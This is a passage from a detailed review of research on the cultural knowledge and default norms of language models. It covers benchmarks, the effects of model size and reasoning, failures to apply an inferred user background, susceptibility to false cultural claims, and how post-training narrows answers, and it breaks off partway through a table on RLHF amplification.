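Newer models didn't consistently beat older ones on *CultureForest*. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 13 points higher than GPT-4.1, from April 2025, on the medium version but slightly lower on the hard one. GPT-4.1 may have had an advantage, because the researchers used it to generate the questions. The highest score on the hard version came from o3, another 2025 model, which beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 2026. Reasoning before answering raised scores only modestly overall, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly lower on the hard version with reasoning (45) than without it (48).

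Size was a more reliable advantage. In the Qwen3.5 family, the hard score rose from 18 for the model with 0.8 billion parameters to 49 for the one with 27 billion. To find out why, the researchers checked whether each model knew the underlying norms. They counted a norm as known if the model accepted a statement of it and rejected the opposite statement. Larger models knew more norms and also made better use of them. Knowing the norms helped models with 4 billion parameters or more, but made almost no difference to the accuracy of those with 0.8 and 2 billion.

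Knowledge of norms did not fully explain the scores, even among the leading models. GPT-5.2 had the highest accuracy on the medium version, although it knew the fewest norms of the leading models. Putting the three relevant norms in the prompt raised every model's score but left the order of the leading models largely unchanged.

The gap in scores between countries didn't shrink as models grew, and on the medium version it widened. This is partly inevitable, because a small model that does badly on almost every country can't have a large gap. But models also tended to do well and badly on the same countries. On the hard version, the correlation between any two models' rankings of countries was between 0.72 and 0.98, so people in a country where one model does badly would gain little by switching to another. However, one small model graded all the answers on the hard version, and if it misjudged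 answers about certain countries, every model would appear weak on those countries.

### What makes the hardest questions hard

In *CulturALL*, published in April, Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2026) set out to write questions that models would fail. The test has 2,610 questions in 14 languages, covering 51 regions. One example is a request in Chinese that requires a model to work out which festival falls in late August, recall what different flowers symbolise and recommend something suitable. A model can recall every fact it needs and still fail to connect them.

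The researchers tried each draft question on three older models. If at least two answered correctly, human annotators tried to make the question harder. They could replace a familiar place such as Hong Kong with a hiking trail there, remove a hint, add a condition such as whether a traveller already has a visa, or combine two questions into one. The researchers also removed any question that every model in the main test got right under every setting.

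| Model (August 2025 or earlier) | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.89% | 44.48% |
| GPT-5 | 37.59% | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36.70% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 32.76% | – |
| Qwen3 235B | 23.68% | 22.49% |

The researchers selected questions for difficulty, so the best score of 44.48% doesn't mean that models get most everyday questions about culture wrong. The comparison between models is more informative. Claude Opus 4 beat the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the best commercial models scored well above the open Qwen models. The test included no newer models, so today's best score could be much higher.

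Search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 6.6 points, which suggests that the model lacked some of the facts. More reasoning raised its score by 5.2 points but made almost no difference to GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Translating the questions into English lowered Gemini's score by 8.1 points. Lin and colleagues suspect that the translations lost cultural cues in the original language.

*The Masked Advantage* (June 2026) offers another reason to ask in the local language. It compared general and culture-specific questions in English and in local languages. Models were often less proficient in the local language, but after the researchers adjusted for this, models generally had better access to local knowledge in that language than in English. A newer model might therefore answer questions about Kazakhstan better because its Kazakh has improved, even if it has learned nothing new about the country.

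Some of the wrong answers on *CulturALL* may be due to flaws in the test. Chinese annotators who had studied Korean, Spanish, English or Japanese wrote the questions in those languages, and the one responsible for Japanese had lived in Japan for only a year. Japanese was also among the harder languages for models. The team checked 100 of the finished questions and found no problems, but native speakers might have disagreed with some of the answers.

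### Does stronger reasoning help?

Wang, Zhu and Sang (2025), in *Reasoning Shapes Alignment*, asked models to infer a country's norms from a small sample of its World Values Survey results. For each survey topic, a model saw five questions with the country's most common answers and wrote general statements, such as that most Americans believe in life after death. These statements mostly describe beliefs and values rather than rules for specific situations. The model then used them to answer the remaining survey questions as a person from that country would.

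Across 18 countries, the statements raised the alignment score (out of 100) by 0.4 points for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, 1.7 for an 8-billion-parameter one and 2.7 for a 14-billion-parameter one. The smallest model also did better with statements written by the larger models than with its own. So the stronger models were better both at inferring useful statements and at applying them.

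Wang and colleagues attribute this to reasoning ability, but the model that was best at reasoning was also their largest, and the smallest was originally a mathematics model. They also tested a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family, trained without long reasoning. It gained 2.3 points from the statements, almost as much as the reasoning model, and scored slightly higher overall (68.9 against 68.2). The evidence is therefore better for general ability than for reasoning as the explanation, and all the gains were small.

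### Fluency, values and consistency

A model can write good Danish without expressing the opinions of Danes. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested whether models that are better at a language also better reflect its speakers' opinions, using Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. They asked models to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and write down the replies. The prompts didn't name a country, because users seldom mention their nationality, so the language was the only clue to whose opinions to give. Another model labelled each reply as for or against, and the researchers compared the share in favour with real survey results.

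One study tested Google's Gemma models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, all from 2024 or earlier. Gemma models that did better on language tests also matched local opinion better in all four languages. For OpenAI's models, the relationship outside English was either negative or too weak to distinguish from chance.

The contrast may arise because the Gemma models differ mainly in size, while OpenAI also changed its post-training between releases to suit its customers. But each series has only three models, so a single unusual one could produce or hide a trend. The prompts also tested only default behaviour, not whether the models could predict Danish opinion if asked.

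A model's self-consistency predicted its alignment with public opinion better than its language ability did. The researchers measured self-consistency by asking about the same topics repeatedly and correlating the results. Repeated samples of real survey respondents correlated at 0.66 to 0.84, and the models were less consistent. Part of the link with alignment is mathematical, because random variation limits any correlation. If a model's self-consistency were 0.4, its answers would be expected to correlate with public opinion at no more than √0.4, or about 0.63, even if public opinion were measured perfectly. A new model could therefore seem to understand Danes better just because its answers had become more consistent.

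*Repertoires, Not Scores* argues that steady answers aren't always good, since culturally competent people respond differently in different contexts. It proposes comparing how much a model's answers shift when the context changes with how much they shift when only the wording changes. A model would do well on this measure if it gave different advice for a family dinner and an office party but kept its advice the same after a trivial rewording.

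One finding in favour of larger models also concerns consistency, not accuracy. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, August 2026) had ten models answer World Values Survey questions for ten countries. It applied cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology that estimates a group's shared answers from how far its members agree, and measured how much of the variation a single shared pattern could explain. Larger models generally showed a stronger consensus than smaller ones. But this comparison analysed each model separately, using its answers to six versions of the prompt, so the stronger consensus means only that a model's answers varied less between versions.

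Accuracy varied greatly by subject. In the five more ethnically diverse countries, the ten models' shared answers matched people's on every question about religious values and 80% of those about corruption, but only 36% of those about science and technology. This is partly because an exact match is harder on the ten-point scale used for science than on the four-point scale used for corruption. In all three subjects, the models agreed with one another more than people did. Pothugunta and Lalor warn that this homogenisation erases real differences of opinion. Stronger agreement among larger models could worsen the homogenisation.

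### Knowing which cultures resemble each other

*Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tested how well eight models know which countries are culturally similar, across 170 countries and nine subjects. A model might know every country's national dish but not which countries have similar cuisines. The researchers asked the same question about every country and recorded the probability the model assigned to each possible answer. They then calculated how similar the answers were between countries and summarized the overall pattern in two numbers.

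The effective rank is roughly the number of distinct patterns in the answers. It is low if a few patterns describe every country and high if many countries need their own. The spectral gap ratio measures how much countries have in common, and is high when most of them resemble one another. MBZUAI's *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), a summary from a university in Abu Dhabi, gives an example of each combination:

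| Subject | Distinct patterns | Similarity between countries |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Few | High: almost all countries are alike |
| Currency | Many | Low: most countries have their own |
| Food | Many | High: local dishes, but shared staples and regional clusters |
| Religion | Few | Low: countries fall into separate blocks |

All eight models treated food as if it were like currency, with little in common between one country and another. The researchers think the models have learned national dishes as stereotyped labels for individual countries and missed the ingredients and cooking styles that neighbours share. Training text may encourage this, because people writing about a country's food tend to emphasise what makes it special.

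The human evidence against the models is weaker than this suggests, so the claim that models misunderstand cuisine depends partly on the researchers' own view of how food cultures are related. Eighty people from 16 world regions ranked the nine subjects by how much they expected answers to vary between countries. They placed convenience foods among the subjects that vary least, but national dishes among those that vary most, along with currency. Their ranking also couldn't show which countries they considered similar.

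Models trained to follow instructions matched the human ranking better than older ones such as GPT-2, but larger models didn't reliably do better than smaller ones. Llama 8B did best, ahead of Llama 70B, and Gemma's 2B and 9B models scored about the same. The researchers suggest that models trained to follow instructions stop improving on this test at around two billion parameters. A plateau alone wouldn't explain why the larger Llama did worse, but with only nine subjects to rank, a small change in the order could be enough to put one model ahead of the other.

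The researchers then tested whether this knowledge mattered in practice. Six models recommended recipes to simulated users, which GPT-4o played based on the breakfast habits of ten volunteers. Over 1,200 conversations, an automatic judge rated how well the recipe suited the user and how hard the model had tried to understand the user first. The Llama models, which had done well on the structural test, asked better questions and gave more suitable recipes. The Gemma models did worse, although they were strong on factual tests. Aya 8B improved only when the researchers prompted it to ask about the user's background.

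Seven of the volunteers rated a sample of the conversations, and their rankings were similar to the judge's, but they found the recipes repetitive and clichéd. Six models are too few to show that knowing how cultures are related leads to better advice, and the Llama models may just have been better at asking questions. *Meta-Cultural Competence* (2025), an earlier position paper, argues that AI systems need ways to clear up cultural misunderstandings even when they know a user's background, because culture keeps changing.

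The study used English prompts and open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so it doesn't show whether the largest commercial models also treat food like currency.

### Which tasks follow general ability?

General and cultural scores can rise together for reasons that have little to do with culture. *XL-SafetyBench* (May 2026) tested ten frontier models in ten languages. Scores on a general knowledge test correlated with cultural sensitivity at 0.84, but at only 0.23 after the researchers removed each model's and each language's average. So a model that does unusually well on general questions in one language is only slightly more likely to be unusually sensitive to culture in that language. The lower correlation doesn't rule out that stronger models are more culturally sensitive overall, because removing each model's average also removes the differences between models.

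The evidence that more capable models do better on cultural tests is strongest for questions with a definite answer, such as those about Polish history, and for tasks that combine several facts or norms. Better recall, language skills and problem-solving all help with these. The evidence is much weaker for tasks that depend on how societies differ. GPT-5.4 was no better than GPT-5 at identifying which of 90 societies were more accepting of a behaviour, and larger models in *CultureForest* improved but did not close the gaps between countries. Whether a model's default opinions match those of a language's speakers seems to depend on the model family, though this evidence comes from old models.

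General ability doesn't guarantee good factual knowledge of every culture either. In the human scoring for *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, published in October 2026, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored five times as high on knowledge as the next best model. Size made no difference to cultural knowledge among the four models in the middle group, which ranged from AfriqueQwen, with 14 billion parameters, to GPT-OSS, with 120 billion.

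## Do models act on the norms they know?

Suppose a user mentions shopping at Fnac, a French chain, and later asks how far away the lighthouse in a photo is. A model may infer that the user is French and be able to state that the French use kilometres, but still answer in miles. Most cultural tests use direct questions about customs, so they can't detect this kind of failure.

### Inferring a user's background without using it

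*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) introduces CAPRI, a dataset built to measure this gap. It contains 4,992 conversations about images, with simulated users from ten countries. In 3,672 of them, the final question is about a quantity that needs a unit or currency, such as the temperature on a thermometer or the price of a chair. The choice of unit or currency is a convention rather than a social norm, since nobody would disapprove of an answer in miles, but there is usually a clear right answer.

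Each conversation comes in six versions. One contains only the question, and another is a chat without cultural hints. A third stops after the first hint, such as the name of a shop or the format of a phone number, and a fourth stops after the second. A fifth includes both hints and runs to its natural end. In the last, the user says which country they are from.

Without hints, models almost never named the right country, though they gave a suitable unit or currency 30–60% of the time. With one hint they identified the country about 80% of the time, and with two they almost always did. Their choice of unit or currency improved much more slowly, even though the prompt told them to suit the answer to the user's cultural background. When the user named the country, the gap narrowed for every model family except Llama. People who played the assistant and saw both hints answered suitably 91% of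 the time.

Without hints, models mostly used metric units rather than miles but gave prices in US dollars. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite quoted dollars every time. The researchers also translated the price conversations into Korean, French and Portuguese, which made the user's country obvious. One Qwen model still quoted dollars in 29% of cases without hints and 5% with two.

The gap largely closed when the researchers told models to infer the user's background before answering. The best models then gave a suitable unit at least as often as they identified the country. A model that mistakes a Brazilian user for a Portuguese one will still correctly choose metres. So the models had information about both the user's country and its conventions, but often failed to combine it without a reminder. Larger models narrowed the gap more than smaller ones. All the models tested were fairly small or built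 for speed, so the strongest chatbots may not need a reminder.

### Choosing the right behaviour and recommending it

Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, made a similar comparison for norms. They wrote 9,261 scenarios about 75 countries, based on the Cultural Atlas. In one, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped birthday present, and the documented custom is for the host to set it aside and open it later. Three models either chose between opening it later and opening it at once, or wrote their own advice. Two other models compared that advice with the documented custom.

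When the prompt named the country, the models chose the documented behaviour from two options far more often than they recommended it in their own words. Arif and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice scores overstate how well models behave in open conversation, which is consistent with other tests. But a model that guesses between two options will be right half the time, so the middle column below adjusts for this.

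| Country named in the prompt | Chose the documented behaviour | Chose it, adjusted for guessing | Recommended it in its own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.6% | 51% | 58.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.7% | 67% | 63.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 87.3% | 75% | 74.5% |

Little of the gap remains after the adjustment, which suggests that guessing explains much of the difference. The adjustment is rough because models' mistakes aren't random.

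The gap is more convincing when the prompt gives a value instead of a country. For example, a prompt might say that avoiding offence is important, then ask how to give feedback on a colleague's flawed plan. With such prompts, Gemma chose the documented behaviour 94.1% of the time but recommended it only 60.8% of the time, a difference that guessing can't explain. A stated value can help a model choose between two actions without leading it to suggest either one.

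Naming the country raised the share of written advice that matched the documented custom by 14.5 points for Llama, 22.6 for Qwen and 22.8 for Gemma. When the country was not named, the models did better on five English-speaking countries than on the rest by 21.8 to 26.3 points. Naming it cut this gap to between 6.9 and 8.7 points. *HiCAP* (2026), which tested a system for culturally adapted dialogue, similarly found that explicit cultural cues helped most for South Africa, India and Saudi Arabia, and less for the United States.

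Arif and colleagues found a possible explanation in the models' internal activity, which they recorded just before each model began to answer, with and without the country's name in the prompt. Naming the United States changed the activity least in all three models. The more a country's name changed the activity, the more the advice about that country tended to improve (correlations of 0.49 to 0.65). When the prompt names no country, the models seem to behave much as if the scenario took place in the United States.

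### Knowledge that a false claim overrides

A wrong answer can mean that a model never learned a custom, or that it learned the custom but followed something else in the prompt. To tell these apart, the researchers named the country and added a false claim, such as that Indonesians open gifts immediately. The share of written advice that matched the real custom fell to between 16% and 43%, lower than when the prompt gave no cultural information. Even in scenarios the models had got right from the country's name alone, Llama resisted the false claim only 26% of the time, Gemma 18% and Qwen 53%.

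The researchers then intervened inside Llama and Gemma. They left the false claim in the prompt but blocked the models' attention to it. Attention is the mechanism that lets a language model draw on earlier words. In the scenarios that the models had previously got right, correct advice rose to 89% for Llama and 86% for Gemma. In those they had got wrong, blocking the claim added only 7 and 19 points. This is what one would expect if the models still had their knowledge of the country and the claim had overridden it.

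Blocking a claim everywhere is much like deleting it, so the recovery is unsurprising. It is more informative that blocking the claim in just four of Llama's 32 layers achieved 73% of the full effect, and blocking it in six of Gemma's 48 achieved 86%. True claims took effect at the same depth. The models apparently process a stated norm the same way whether or not it fits what they have learned, and do little to check it.

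The models resisted a false claim only 5–8% of the time when the prompt attributed it to a guide to local customs. They resisted it 31–86% of the time when the prompt presented it as hearsay, and 43–91% when the user expressed doubt. This is a problem for chatbots that search the web, because the errors they retrieve usually come with a source.

Adding cultural knowledge by training the models on good answers about 67 countries improved their advice when the prompt gave only the country, but made them even more likely to accept false claims. Adding examples that corrected such claims raised resistance to 85–93%, including for eight countries that were not in the training data. However, the models then followed true claims 5 to 7 percentage points less often than before any training.

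### Understanding a dialect and answering in it

A reply can respect a custom and still sound foreign. Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues*, tested this with ArabCulture-Dialogue, a set of 3,471 conversations from 13 countries. Each conversation appears in both Modern Standard Arabic, the language of newspapers and textbooks, and the country's dialect. MBZUAI's *AI can spot the right answer at an Emirati wedding* (2026) describes one in which a man carries an incense burner among wedding guests. The correct answer is that he is perfuming the guests to honour them, and the wrong answers are that he is disinfecting the hall or staging a folk performance.

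GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right answer about 94–95% of the time in both standard Arabic and dialect. But when the researchers asked them to continue a conversation in a particular country's dialect, an automatic language identifier detected the right dialect in only 45% of GPT-5's replies and 50% of Gemini's. The gap was even larger for Hala-9B, a small model specialised in Arabic, which answered 73% of the dialect questions correctly but gave fewer than 2% of its replies in the right dialect.

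Part of the gap may come from the dialect identifier. It gave GPT-5 a score of zero for the UAE, Libya, Sudan and Yemen, which would be surprising if it could reliably recognise those dialects. It also recognised GPT-5's standard Arabic only 72% of the time. The quality ratings, by contrast, may be too high, because GPT-5 was the judge. It gave its own replies 0.96 out of 1, and in a separate translation task it rated its dialect translations above those by native speakers. Ratings from people in each country would be more trustworthy than either measure.

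Even so, the weakness is plausible. Arabic speakers mostly write formal texts in Standard Arabic, and neighbouring dialects overlap, so a model can easily end up writing in a generic regional style. Its advice about an Emirati wedding may then sound Saudi to an Emirati user.

### Expecting too much punishment

Advice about a norm also depends on how others will react if someone breaks it. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) collected 450 everyday breaches described on Reddit, such as wearing a brother's underwear. They asked 871 Americans to rate how wrong three of these acts were and to say how people close to the offender, acquaintances and strangers would respond, and how they should. The options included praise, doing nothing, gossip, confrontation and informing an authority.

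| What participants expected | Family and close friends | Acquaintances | Strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 22% | 38% | 60% |
| Confront the offender | 35% | 12.5% | 8% |

Six models answered the same questions. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rated the acts about as wrong as people did, but all six models expected more punishment. They exaggerated gossip the most, especially among acquaintances, and the open models exaggerated it more than the others. When the researchers asked what people should do, the models tended to switch from gossip to verbal confrontation, while participants still favoured restraint.

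The models did worst at predicting how strangers would react. Rai and colleagues simplified each answer to whether an observer would punish the offender at all, then scored the predictions from 0 to 1, with both missed punishments and false alarms lowering the score. The average score fell from about 0.8 for observers close to the offender to 0.48 for strangers. Some of this drop is inevitable, because such scores tend to be lower for rarer events and strangers seldom punish anyone.

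The models also predicted less often than participants did that family and close friends would feel shame or guilt, as when someone is ashamed of a brother's behaviour. These feelings made up 19% of the emotions participants expected in this group, but only 4–11% of those the models predicted. People who feel implicated in a breach may try to put things right, so a model that predicts only anger and disgust may fail to identify someone who could help.

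Rai and colleagues suggest several causes. People write more about outrage than about the times they let something pass, and post-training may reward decisive answers or open condemnation. The researchers didn't test any base models, so they can't say which stage of training is responsible. The human answers were also predictions, not observed reactions. People often overestimate how much others will punish, and if they did so here, the models' predictions are even less accurate than they appear. Someone who asks a chatbot how colleagues will take a minor lapse could worry needlessly.

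### When a custom conflicts with a person's wish

In *Whose Norms?*, Borah and colleagues had models choose between following a custom and following a person's preference when the two conflicted. In one scenario, guests in India customarily wait for the host before eating, but one guest would rather start while the food is hot. The study used more than 300,000 variations on such conflicts, changing the people's ages, genders and countries.

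The models differed widely in how often they put the preference ahead of the custom. On the larger of the two sets of scenarios, Llama 3.1 8B did so in 34% of cases and Mistral 7B in under 1%. Most models gave more weight to the preference when both people in the scenario shared it, but Mistral still almost always enforced the custom.

Post-training changed these priorities in different directions for different models. The post-trained version of Llama favoured personal preferences much more often than its base model did, and Qwen's did so slightly more often. The post-trained versions of Mistral, DeepSeek and OLMo gave more weight to custom than their base models did. Borah and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness may lead models to favour the user's wishes, while training for respectful answers may lead them to favour custom. This is only a guess, because they had little information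 about the developers' training data.

Model size made no consistent difference. Llama's 70-billion-parameter version favoured personal preferences less often than its 8-billion-parameter version (29% against 34%), but the larger Qwen model favoured them more often than the smaller one (17% against 13%). A larger model may know a custom better, but that knowledge doesn't determine how strictly to apply it.

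The researchers also asked 200 people from five countries what they would do in 63 of these situations and what would be socially appropriate. The two answers often differed. Brazilians put the preference first in 42% of their choices but considered this appropriate in 30% of cases. For Americans, the figures were 23% and 27%.

A model can match the majority's choice without reflecting the minority's. If 70% of people would follow the custom in each situation, a model that always follows it doesn't reflect the other 30%. When asked what was appropriate, Qwen chose the custom in about 97% of cases, whereas people chose it in 59–81%, depending on their country. Qwen often matched the majority's choice but had the largest error in the proportions.

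The majority's answer may be good enough for a user who wants the safest course of action, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know how much leeway they have. It would also mislead researchers who use models to simulate a population's behavior.

Some of the choices also depended on the order of the options. In a check with five of the smaller models, OLMo picked the answer that it would personally follow the custom 42% of the time when that answer came first and 88% when it came second. The researchers randomised the order in the main experiment, so this didn't systematically favour either answer, but a choice that changes with the order is hard to see as a settled priority.

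### When adapting is the wrong response

A model has to infer a user's culture before adapting to it. In CAPRI, the hints include names such as Wei and Chloé, and the right answer for a Chinese user is in metres. But a real user called Wei may have grown up in Chicago and want answers in feet. Miao and colleagues warn that personalisation can reinforce stereotypes and overlook people with more than one culture. They chose units of measurement partly because mistakes there do little harm. Inferring a user's religion from her name and leaving pork out of her recipes would be much more presumptuous.

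Naming a country can also bring in assumptions about how strict its people are. The models that Borah and colleagues tested were more likely to put personal preferences first in Western and Latin American settings than in South Asian, East Asian or Middle Eastern ones. Some of this may reflect real differences, since the country also strongly influenced people's answers. But people agreed less about their own countries, which suggests that customs look more negotiable to those who live with them. A model that treats Indian customs as binding may therefore hold an Indian user to them more strictly than her own family would.

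A model is sometimes right to accept what a user says about a custom. A woman in Jakarta who says her family opens presents immediately knows her family's custom best, even if she is wrong about Indonesia as a whole. Arif and colleagues warn that a model trained to resist false claims could dismiss someone who describes a real custom of their own community. They also found that this training made models less willing to follow a genuine request from a person in the scenario. Ideally, a model would check general claims about a country but accept what people say about their own households.

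A model can often avoid the guess. It can give a distance in both kilometres and miles, or ask where the user lives before recommending how much to tip. Most of these experiments ruled out such answers by requiring a single unit or one of two actions. The guest with the cooling food could also, for example, ask the host whether anyone would mind if she started.

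## Whose norms does a model follow by default, and how does post-training shape them?

Studies of values find that when a prompt names no culture or point of view, a chatbot's default answers usually resemble those of people in rich Western countries. Experiments suggest that post-training can turn a slight preference into a nearly fixed answer and make other views harder to bring out.

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) uses the same map of traditional versus secular and survival versus self-expression values as Daryani and colleagues. Its latest version covers five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-4o (2024). The researchers told each model to answer as "an average human being" and compared its position on the map with those of 107 countries and territories.

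All five models were near English-speaking and Protestant European countries on the cultural map. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. A model that accurately represented the average person would have been near the middle. The models consistently favoured self-expression values, such as tolerance of diversity and support for gender equality. They differed more on religion and authority, but with no steady trend from older models to newer ones.

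Other developers' models have a similar lean. In *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), Rigouts Terryn and Bulté put 63 questions to ten models from American, European and Chinese companies, in 11 languages. The models gave fairly neutral answers on most topics and progressive ones on some, such as social tolerance. Whichever company made them, the models leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Finland wasn't among the 11 countries compared, so the study couldn't have found a resemblance to it. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that models don't simply favour their developers' home countries.

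Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five newer open models on the same map, but assigned them jobs instead of nationalities. Across 234 occupations, most answers stayed on the self-expression side, many of them near Protestant Europe. When assigned the job of auditor or risk analyst, the models gave more secular answers, closer to the group of countries the map labels Confucian. The researchers had no survey results for real auditors, so they could measure how far a job title moves the models' default answers, but not whether it brings them closer to those of real auditors.

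These studies all concern values. For everyday norms, three of four models gave default ratings closest to their own ratings for the United States, but these didn't match real Americans' ratings especially well.

### Naming a country

The simplest remedy is to name a country in the prompt. When Tao and colleagues told the models to answer as someone born and living in a particular country, the answers moved closer to that country's survey results for 71% of countries with GPT-4o, 78% with GPT-4 and 81% with GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4o's average distance from the survey results fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and its distance from Jordan's results fell from 4.10 to 0.36.

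But GPT-4o got worse at some countries that its default answers already matched closely. Its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, and its distance from Switzerland from 0.45 to 2.48. Almost any change would have worsened such close matches, but the new distances are larger than the average for all countries, so the model seems to have been wrong about how Finns and the Swiss differ from other people. Naming the country helped GPT-3 with 80% of countries but reduced its average distance only from 2.39 to 2.11, so the share of countries that improve can also be misleading.

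Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found that writing prompts in the local language changed models' answers about as much as naming a nationality did, but naming a nationality brought the answers closer to people's. Doing both worked no better than naming the nationality in English.

Even then, the models understated some large disagreements, such as whether abortion is justifiable. The researchers measured the differences between countries by dividing the standard deviation by the average. This ratio was 0.45 for people. For the models, it was 0.18 when English prompts named a nationality and 0.07 when the prompts changed language without naming a nationality. On many less controversial questions, the models' answers varied at least as much between countries as people's did.

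In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of mentioning a country in a prompt. They asked newer models 101 questions from the World Values Survey, using seven languages and 13 countries. One prompt said where the user was from, another told the model to answer as a person from that country, and a third asked it to predict such a person's answer. The table shows how much closer the answers were to the survey with each prompt than with an English prompt that named no country. With that English prompt, the gap was 0.31 to 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1.

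| Model | Local language only | User's country | Role-play | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, where it did no better than role-play. Gemini's result is less certain because the model gave no usable answer to 21% of the prediction prompts. The gains were largest on subjects such as religion, gender roles and work, and smaller on democracy and trust in institutions.

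The improvements look small partly because of how the researchers measured the gap. They compared a single answer from the model with the spread of people's answers. If 60% of Jordanians say yes to a question and 40% say no, even the best single answer leaves a gap of 0.4. Even a model with perfect information about every country would therefore have a gap well above zero.

Telling the model where the user was from barely changed how well GPT-5.4's answers matched the survey and made Qwen's match slightly worse. This isn't necessarily a fault, because a Jordanian who asks a chatbot about gender roles may not want the average Jordanian's opinion. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether the model should give it. Someone who wants to know what Jordanians think will usually get a better answer by asking the model to predict their views.

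*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* found a trade-off between how accurately a model tailors its answers to a culture and how varied those answers are.

### A lean towards Japan

Models show a different kind of default when they have to choose a country themselves. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) asked eight models 1,320 questions in each of 24 languages. For example, they asked what values shape family life in a region or place, and told the model to pick the place.

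In 43% to 78% of answers, depending on the model, the models picked a country where the language of the prompt is official. Among the remaining answers, Japan was the most common choice for five models and the United States for two, and the two countries tied for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

This way of counting favours Japan, because it discards every American answer to an English prompt. English prompts produced 2,893 of the 13,261 references to Japan. In the 22 languages that are official in neither country, the models named Japan 10,368 times and the United States 8,782 times, and each country led in 11. The models still name Japan remarkably often, but "obsessed" is too strong a description.

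A model that chooses Japan as an example also doesn't necessarily follow Japanese norms. It might describe Japanese family life because it seems distinctive, then give advice based on American norms to a user who has quarrelled with his father. The result therefore doesn't contradict the studies that found models' values lean Western.

The researchers compared base models with their post-trained versions, using English prompts, to find out when in training the answers become concentrated on a few countries. They measured how evenly the answers were spread across countries, on a scale where 1 is perfectly even. Evenness fell in seven of eight pairs, for example from 0.79 to 0.65 for Llama 3.1 70B. References to both Japan and the United States increased. Most post-trained models named more countries than their base models did, but they named a few of them much more often.

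The researchers could also test OLMo models at stages between the base and finished versions. Most of the change happened during supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training where a model learns to imitate example answers. Evenness in OLMo 2 7B fell from 0.84 to 0.63 at this stage and was 0.64 in the finished model. Base models continue text while post-trained models answer requests, so some of the difference may come from how they handle the prompt. The fine-tuned and finished OLMo models handle prompts more similarly, and comparing them suggests that later training did little to restore evenness.

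### What the later training data contains

The examples used in post-training are a plausible cause, because few of them have much to do with culture. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label 5.6 million items from ten datasets by whether they contained cultural content, such as a festival, a political preference or a stereotype. The datasets included one for each main kind of training.

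| Type of training data | Cultural content, all subjects | Cultural content, humanities and arts |
|---|---|---|
| Web text for pre-training | 65% | 88% |
| Instructions for fine-tuning | 12% | 49% |
| Prompts with rated answers | 18% | 36% |
| Reasoning problems | 0.8% | 26% |

Mathematics explains part of the decline. It made up 42% of the fine-tuning instructions and 89% of the reasoning problems, but almost none of the web text. It also explains why the share rises from 12% to 18% for the prompts with rated answers, only 4% of which were about mathematics. But the share also declines within the humanities and arts, so the change of subject doesn't explain all of the decline, though the last figure in that column comes from only 73 items.

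The percentages are rough. People who checked the labels often disagreed about what counted as cultural, and the researchers labelled the prompts in the post-training data but not the answers. Their sample of web text also gave smaller languages far more weight than a typical training corpus does.

A small share of cultural content doesn't explain why models would come to favour Japan in particular. The fine-tuning instructions came from Dolci, the public collection used to train the OLMo 3 models, which were among those that became less balanced in the Japan study. Researchers could therefore search Dolci for Japanese examples, remove some and retrain the model.

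### How training can amplify a majority

The next part of post-training uses preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which answers raters prefer, then adjust the chatbot to earn high rewards without moving too far from the model it started as. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, explain how this can turn a small majority into a large one. In theory, the best solution to the training problem gives an answer *y* this probability:

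π(*y*) ∝ π_base(*y*) × exp(β × *r*(*y*))

Here π_base(*y*) is the answer's probability before this training and *r*(*y*) is its reward. A higher β means stronger training pressure and a weaker pull back towards the original model. ∝ means the results must still be scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a user asks whether to take a good job far from her parents. Before training, a model advises her to go 60% of the time and otherwise to stay, and the advice to go gets 0.2 more reward. With β = 10, training multiplies the odds of that advice by exp(10 × 0.2), or about 7.4. The odds rise from 1.5 to about 11, so the model now advises her to go about 92% of the time. With β = 30, the multiplier is about 403, and the model advises her to go 99.8% of the time.

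| β | Advice to go, if it starts at 60% | Advice to go, if it starts at 40% |
|---|---|---|
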